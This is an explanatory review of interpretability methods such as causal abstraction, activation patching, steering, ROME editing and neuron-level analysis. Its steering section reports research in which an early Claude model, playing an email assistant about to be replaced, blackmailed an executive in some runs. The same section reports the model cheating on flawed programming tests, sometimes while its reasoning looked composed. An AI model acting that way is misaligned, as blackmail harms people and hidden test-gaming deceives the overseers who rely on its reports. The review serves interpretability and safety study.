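*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with the task of adding three numbers. One algorithm adds the first two to get a partial sum, S, and then adds the third. Suppose some component of a network holds S. The base input is 1, 2, 3, so S is 3 and the answer is 6. The source input is 4, 5, 6, so S is 9 and the answer is 15. Copying the component's content from the source run into the base run should replace 3 with 9 and leave the base's third number in place, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which is the right answer to neither input. Checking for 12 tells the experimenter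 much more than checking only whether the answer is still 6.

Even so, one pair of inputs is not enough to identify what the component holds. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so the answer would also be 12 if the component held the sum of the second and third numbers. A second source, 2, 4, 10, distinguishes the two hypotheses. The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts when the base is 1, 2, 3.

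| What the component holds | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 2, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 7 |
| S, the first plus the second | 12 | 9 |
| The second plus the third | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 16 |

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a definition. It starts with an alignment, which pairs each variable of the algorithm with a component of the network and translates the component's activations into the variable's values. Given this alignment, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in an agreed set,

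τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. In the example, ω turns "give the component its activation from 4, 5, 6" into "set S to 9", and both sides of the equation should then give 12. Geiger and colleagues propose this as an account of what it takes for any physical system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm.

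Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if the source is always the same as the base, the swaps change nothing and the IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy. A high IIA therefore means little unless an irrelevant component would fail many of the swaps. If the source were 2, 1, 9, for example, S would be 3 in both runs, and an irrelevant component would pass the test. In a task with only two possible answers, it would also pass many swaps by chance.

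### Searching for a direction

S might not be in any single neuron. In the toy network, shape was spread over two units, and copying only one of them would have produced a tie. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Each input, x₁ or x₂, is 1 if true and 0 if false. The hidden units are

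h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose h₁ represents the first input and h₂ the second. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's would make both inputs true, so copying h₁ from the source run to the base run should change the answer to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the base run, so they add up to 1.54 and the answer stays "false".

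The hypothesis is wrong about the neurons, but the network does keep the two inputs apart. Changing x₁ moves the hidden activations along the direction w = (0.94, 0.34), and changing x₂ moves them at a right angle to it. We can therefore swap only the part of the activations that lies along w:

new h = h(base) + (w·h(source) − w·h(base))w.

The base's activations are (−0.34, 0.94), which is position 0 along w, and the source's are at position 1. The swap adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34), which gives (0.60, 1.28). The two new activations add up to 1.88, and the answer changes to "true", as predicted.

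In this example, one can read w off the weights. In a large network, distributed alignment search (DAS) finds its equivalent by training. The search starts with arbitrary directions, swaps activations along them for many pairs of inputs, and compares each output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the directions in small steps to reduce the mismatch. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes, training changes only the alignment between the network and the algorithm. A search for S in a network that adds three numbers would use targets such as 12 for the pair above. The main difference from a probe is that a probe learns to read S from the activations, while DAS looks for directions along which changing the activations has the effect that changing S should have.

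Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a network that had learned the same task as the circuit with shapes and faces, but with four objects of one kind. They found directions for "the first two objects are equal" and "the last two objects are equal" with an IIA of 100%. They also reached 100% on a language task in which a model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word. The algorithm had a single variable for whether one of the two differing words implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

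But the directions in the language model contained two separate representations, one for each word. Copying both also copies the relation between the words, so the swaps succeeded although nothing there encoded the relation itself. In the network for comparing pairs, attempts to break down the representation of equality in this way failed.

The same problem affects the search for S. A component that holds the first two numbers separately would also produce 12, since 4 + 5 + 3 is 12. To show that the network has already added them, a researcher would have to check that no smaller part of the component controls one of the numbers alone. Another problem is that a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. DAS reduces this risk by using only linear directions.

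### Partial sums in GPT-2

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the 12-layer language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. They then used DAS to look for each number, each partial sum and the total in the residual stream after every layer.

Each of the three numbers could be located separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only their total could be. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums. This may be because GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so while it processes the second number it can combine it with the first but not the third. However, the sum of the first two predicted only some of the swaps correctly, so GPT-2 doesn't seem to finish computing that sum in one layer and add the third number in a later one.

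The hypothesis that a layer holds the total scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where the model had not yet added anything. Those layers hold all three numbers, so copying their contents from a run on 4, 5, 6 makes the model output 15 whether or not it has already added them. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis that doesn't specify intermediate steps.

To explain the middle layers, Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the model is in different states for different inputs. They combine several simple algorithms and assign each input to the one that best predicts the results of its swaps, or to none. Leaving more inputs unassigned raises the IIA on the rest, so the IIA of such a combination means little without the share of inputs it covers.

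### Probes, ablation and patching on one network

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used all three kinds of test on a task where the possible intermediate steps are known. Their networks receive a number N, a base B and a position D, and report the digit at that position when N is written in base B. Positions count from 0 at the right. The formula is

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

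where the brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 255/16 is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, so the digit is 15. For D = 2, the quotient is just under 1, and the digit is 0.

Three 10-layer transformers, trained from different starting weights, answered 99.83% of new questions correctly on average. Linear probes gave some evidence that they followed the formula. At the token for D, the probes predicted B^D perfectly and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 for a linear model given only the raw values of N, B and D. But the intermediate quantities could also be decoded to a substantial degree from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained ones.

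Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the positions that produce the answer to the token for D. Blocking it in all layers lowered accuracy to 32%. Blocking it from layer 4 onwards made almost no difference, blocking it from layer 2 onwards left accuracy at 91%, and blocking it from layer 1 onwards lowered accuracy to 35%. The answer therefore depends mainly on what the output positions read from this token in the early layers, although the quotient is still easy to decode from the token in later layers.

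Patching showed that the output positions read the value of D from its token, rather than the quotient. The experimenters replaced only the information that passes from the token for D to the output positions, and left the token's own activations alone. Suppose the base is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1 and the source differs only in having N = 100. The source's quotient is 6.25, so if the output positions were reading the quotient, the answer should move from 15 towards 6. In tests of this kind, the answer matched the base in 100% of cases, as it did when the source differed only in B. When the source differed only in D, the answer matched the source in 99.84% of cases.

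All three methods indicate that the token for D carries something relevant to the answer, and both ablation and patching indicate that the early layers matter most. Patching layer 1 alone produced the source's answer in 68% of cases where D differed. The probe results suggested that the networks pass on a quotient, but the patching results show that they pass on only the requested position. A further search found that N, B and D mostly reach the output positions by separate routes.

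The networks may still calculate the quotient at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyse in detail. Their result rules out one place where the probes suggested the calculation happened. Because the networks were small and trained only on this task, the result does not show how often probes would be misleading in a large language model.

### Steering

Patching needs a source input that differs from the base in the right way. For a concept such as desperation, it is hard to write two prompts that differ in nothing else. Steering avoids this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations:

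new h = h + αv.

In steering, the direction v stands for the concept, and the experimenter chooses the strength α. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a fixed, very high value was a similar intervention. Steering is a coarser test than patching because it may create an activation that no real input produces, and because the experimenter usually predicts only that some behaviour will become more or less common.

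Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used steering to study Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, spread over 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards. The vector for an emotion is

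v = (average for that emotion) − (average over all emotions).

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, since these could have produced misleading readings.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level and left the rest of the text nearly unchanged, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

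Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model pairs of activities and recorded which it preferred. From 4,032 such choices, they calculated an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, for each of 64 activities. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

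Across the 35 emotion vectors tested, the correlation between an emotion's link to preference and the effect of adding its vector on preference was 0.85. This is better evidence than successful steering with a single vector, because the unsteered measurements predicted which vectors would raise preferences, which would lower them and by roughly how much. But the steering was strong, since each added vector was half the usual length of the residual stream at that layer.

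The researchers also steered the model in tests of misconduct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a scenario in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and reads emails showing that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the early version's rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

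Steering had similar effects on reward hacking, which here means passing a programming test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of solving the task. On tasks with no honest solution, adding "desperate" made cheating more common and adding "calm" made it less common. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so the text alone would not have revealed the change.

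The effect of a given dose is also hard to predict. A moderate dose of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large dose the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. An experimenter who counted only blackmail might conclude that the large dose had less effect than the moderate one.

### What steering leaves open

A steering effect shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that they depend on it when the network runs without steering. Suppose we add to the toy network a unit that is 0 on all four inputs and has a weight of 1 to the output. Setting this unit to 2 makes every answer "square", even though the unit contributes nothing to the network's normal answers.

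The "desperate" vector, by contrast, is active without steering. Anthropic reports that its activation rose while the model reasoned about how little time was left and decided on blackmail, then returned to its usual level when the model went back to ordinary emails. Strengthening the vector also makes blackmail more likely. Together, these findings make it plausible that the vector contributes to blackmail in the 22% of unsteered cases where it occurs. But the natural rise could be too small to affect the decision, or could accompany a decision that the model reaches by other means.

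A more direct test would repeat unsteered runs that ended in blackmail, this time holding the activation along the "desperate" direction at its level for routine emails. If the model then stopped blackmailing but understood the emails as before, this would show that its normal behaviour depends on that direction. Adding "calm" cannot replace this test, because it could suppress blackmail through a mechanism unrelated to desperation.

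The label is also uncertain, because the vector raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". Later layers might be responding to urgency or to having few options, which would usually accompany desperation in the stories.

### Where does a model store a fact?

Researchers studying factual knowledge have compared patching with changing the model's weights, which is a more permanent intervention. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began with causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt with noise, instead of using a second prompt, and then restores the behaviour.

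They first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. They measured

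indirect effect = P(right answer with noise and one restored activation) − P(right answer with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at just the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Much of the effect came from the blocks of ordinary neurons in the middle layers. Restoring their contributions at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

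They tested this by editing the weights of one such block with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the weights W as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk = v. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME finds the key that the block receives for "Space Needle" and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then makes a small change to W that links the two while disturbing other keys as little as possible. On a standard set of facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

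Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found little relation between the size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer and how well the fact could be edited there, although the success of these edits had seemed to confirm that tracing showed where the facts were. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several different layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside the layers that researchers usually edit, and ROME changed them anyway. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

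The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. There was little variation left for tracing to explain, though, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the apparent importance of layer choice. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

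An edit can succeed at a layer that tracing did not point to. One proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. This would also explain why a successful edit does not show that the original fact was stored at that layer.

Later studies have found closer agreement between tracing effects and editing success in some models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger average tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. Across LLaDA's layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33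 in Dream, because editing kept working at layers where the tracing effect had declined.

These results don't directly contradict those of Hase and colleagues. They compare averages for different layers or positions, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing could identify a region where edits generally work well and still be useless for choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

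The layer identified by tracing can also change with the wording of the prompt, even for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and of the output measure can also change which components appear important. Heimersheim and Nanda add that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

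Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stored", which covers three claims. A fact may be readable from a small part of the model, which a probe can test. Recalling the fact may depend on a small set of activations, which patching and ablation can test. Or altering a small set of weights may change the fact, which only editing can test. Someone who wants to correct a fact needs the third kind of evidence, and should compare edits at several places and check that unrelated facts survive. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* chooses where to edit by trying edits across layers and token positions instead of relying on tracing alone.

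## Should one look at neurons, directions or whole populations?

When Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the output of a block of 6,400 neurons at once. This let them identify a layer and a word, but not whether a fact depends on one neuron in the block, a few dozen or all of them. The choice of unit can also hide a dependence completely. Deleting single units from the toy network in the first section suggests that none of them matters, even though testing the direction (1, 0, 1) reveals the shape.

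Locating a function in one part of a network involves choosing a unit, such as a neuron, a direction or a population. Hu and colleagues recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis. After finding a selective neuron, one can check whether the rest of the population also carries the information. If the finding is instead a pattern across a population, a few of its neurons may be enough to explain the behaviour, which can also be checked.

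### One cell or many

The simplest hypothesis is that every concept has its own neuron. The standard caricature is the "grandmother cell", which would fire for one's grandmother and nobody else. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists seriously proposed that the brain represents objects with "gnostic" cells, each devoted to one familiar thing, and with cells that respond to faces. As Hu and colleagues recount, neuroscientists later turned to what many cells represent together.

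A distributed code, which represents each concept by a combination of cells, has far more capacity than a code with one cell per concept. Ten cells that are either on or off can represent ten concepts with one cell each, or 1,023 if every combination of active cells can stand for a concept. But combinations become ambiguous when two concepts occur together. Suppose one concept turns on cells 1 and 2, and another turns on cells 3 and 4. Together they turn on all four cells, which is also what happens when a concept that uses cells 1 and 3 occurs with one that uses cells 2 and 4.

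Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and working memory, as evidence that looking at single neurons can miss how information is organised. In that study, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those variables.

For example, a task variable t is +1 or −1, and the animal's alertness u is a whole number from −10 to 10. One neuron's activity, measured from its usual level, is u + t, and another's is u − t. If the first neuron's activity is 5, u could be 4 and t 1, or u could be 6 and t −1. Either neuron alone reveals almost nothing about t, so an experimenter looking for selective neurons would discard both. But the first activity minus the second is always 2t, so the two together determine t.

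The prefrontal result, like a probe's score, shows what a researcher can recover by recording from many cells, but not whether other brain regions use the same combination of those cells' activity.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* makes a similar argument about artificial networks. It compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons reflected the network's function less completely and were less interpretable than those based on principal components.

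### Three concepts in two dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection to each other. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons. It can use the directions

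A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point 120 degrees apart. A later neuron can read a concept by using the two numbers in the concept's direction as its weights and turning negative totals into zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
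| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, its reading is exact. When two are present, each reading is halved, and when all three are present, the readings cancel to zero, just as if none were present. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs. If each occurs in half of inputs, that figure rises to 50%, so superposition works better when concepts are rare. A network that gave each neuron its own concept could not represent C.

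Neither neuron in this network has a natural label. Deleting the second neuron leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable, so an experimenter might call it the "B or C" neuron and miss that the network represents A, B and C as three directions. Larger networks have room for many more concepts with less interference. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in this network.

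A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can lie at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons. An example is the tiny network from the previous section that decides whether two inputs are both true. Both of its hidden units respond to both inputs, although there are enough units for each input to have its own. Networks may also encode concepts in non-linear ways, which can make a neuron polysemantic without superposition.

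### Why SAE features are not unique

If concepts overlap in this way, the natural unit is a direction and not a neuron. Researchers then have to find the directions, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the activations h as a sum of directions dᵢ, each of length 1, with strengths fᵢ that are never negative. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

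The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes using many features at once, and the researcher sets its weight, λ.

The features an SAE finds depend on such settings. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square gives (1, 1). An SAE with two features can reconstruct this by using both at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a third feature can reconstruct it using the single direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. The larger SAE may therefore contain a "red square" feature even though the network has nothing dedicated to red squares.

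Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who showed that a model's activity can be decomposed into SAE features in more than one way. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs even though the subspaces they span (planes or higher-dimensional regions) are reproducible. In the example, two SAEs could agree on the plane that holds colour and shape but divide it into different features.

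Steering with a feature still shows what moving the activations in that direction does, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But a claim that a model has a feature for something also depends on the SAE that produced the feature. A claim about the subspace is safer, though less specific.

### The argument for returning to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the standard examples that had led the field away from neurons. One was a circuit that Cammarata had found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata later found that no later neuron reads that combination. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports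 a simpler explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, which is that it responds to a V shape common to cats and cars.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

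Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which the range of inputs a neuron detects grows during training through related steps. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron could easily miss the connection.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

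The new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata makes the same point with the example of a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. People can also easily think of a link between two concepts after seeing them in the same neuron. A fairer test would mix real pairs with random ones and ask raters who don't know which is which to judge how related the concepts in each pair are.

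### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. In this model, a neuron's activation is

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

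where x is the neuron's input and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU works as a gate: it is near zero for very negative totals and leaves large positive totals almost unchanged. When the gate is open, the sign of u·x decides whether the activation is positive or negative, which is why a neuron can have two poles.

Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones responded to it, and grouped the results into "modes", each a different computational role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their causal effect. A few were more mixed, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

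AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. The descriptions also helped produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

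It is hard to write a text that drives a neuron to a record level using a wrong description, although a description of only one of the neuron's modes would be enough. The 95% is weaker evidence because the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. Rare abilities could also be seriously damaged even though the average loss rose only slightly. If all tokens started with the same loss, nearly quadrupling it on 1% of them would raise the average by 2.9%.

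testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on, since safety researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the method on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

The sparsity result also came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number rose with size in all four families that don't use a mixture of experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that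 Tigges and colleagues tested, needed 12% of its active neurons after inneratom-ai included a block that they had left untouched. An explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token would be long even if each neuron had a clear description.

### What a neuron contributes

Most descriptions of neurons start with the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at their outputs. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens, then tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

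One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the same contribution to later layers by adding "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't reveal the connection.

Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would never contribute both at once, so this result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of a model.

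Facts were less localized, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore have interpretable neurons without storing a fact in any single place. It also doesn't need a neuron for every fact, since 100 neurons can form 161,700 different groups of three.

Neurons can be useful even if they are not the best unit for every purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

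### Predictions that would separate the views

Researchers still disagree despite these results. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats polysemantic neurons as an obstacle to reading a network's weights, because each one contributes to several features depending on the context. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much.

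Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because interference would create too much noise if superposition were everywhere, and because compression is needed much more in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons add their outputs to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. On this view, neurons could be good units for describing what a model computes, but anyone reading the stream between layers would still have to deal with overlapping directions.

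The disagreement about neurons leads to different predictions:

| Experiment | If neurons hold concepts in superposition | If neurons are natural units |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model again from different starting weights | Neurons combine different, mostly unrelated concepts | Neurons again combine related concepts |
| Train a smaller model | More unrelated concepts share a neuron | Neurons cover broader concepts |
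| Remove weak activations | Concepts carried by many small activations are lost | Most behaviour survives |
| Change a group of neurons | Descriptions of single neurons often fail to predict the effect | Descriptions of single neurons usually predict the effect |

Cammarata's retrained image classifiers support the second view on model size, but a language model has to represent many more rare concepts, and superposition should help most with those. The evidence on weak activations is mixed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B performed almost as well without them, but the smallest Gemma 3 model needed more than a third of its neurons to lose as little performance.

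The experiment on groups is the most informative for locating a function, because Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. A researcher could use descriptions of single neurons to predict how the output will change when a whole group's activations are replaced with those from another input, and then make the swap. If the predictions failed even though every description was accurate for its own neuron, the group would be carrying something that the descriptions left out. The same swaps could then test whether a direction found by distributed alignment search predicts the changes better.

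## Can language and kinds of reasoning be located in language models?

Language models contain small groups of units that matter much more for some abilities than for others. The evidence is strongest for language. For reasoning about numbers, physical objects or other people's minds, the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the units, and two studies that chose them differently reached nearly opposite conclusions.

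### A method from brain imaging

The same brain function can be in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists often find a region by what it responds to. They use a localiser, a contrast between two sets of stimuli that ideally differ only in whether they engage the function. To find the language network, they scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences. To find the multiple demand network, which is active in many kinds of demanding problem, they compare responses to hard and easy sums.

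To study theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want), researchers compare stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph or map. In both, something no longer matches the world, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied these localisers to language models. For language, they used 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words. Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They scored each unit with

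t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of its activation on the two sets. A unit that averages 0.9 on sentences and 0.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on both, has a t of about 5.5. The 1% of units with the highest t are the model's "language units".

### Removing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units in 18 models and, in ten of them, removed these units by setting them to zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units, three times per model. The table shows the average percentage score on three language benchmarks for five of the models and for all ten together.

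| Model | Intact | Without language units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Average of all ten | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

On one of the benchmarks, where the task is to pick the more acceptable of two sentences, several models' accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Without its language units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" mostly by repeating the word "fool".

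These units clearly matter more for language than random ones do, but the experiment does not show that they matter only for language. People with damage confined to the language areas of the brain have serious trouble with language, yet largely keep their capacity for arithmetic, reasoning and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the models showed no such separation. Without the language units, a model can't process the language in its input, so it fails at any task presented in words.

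Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation for the damage. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and storing those activations less precisely can ruin the model's performance. A search for large differences in activation will tend to pick such units, and setting them to zero would badly damage performance whatever their function.

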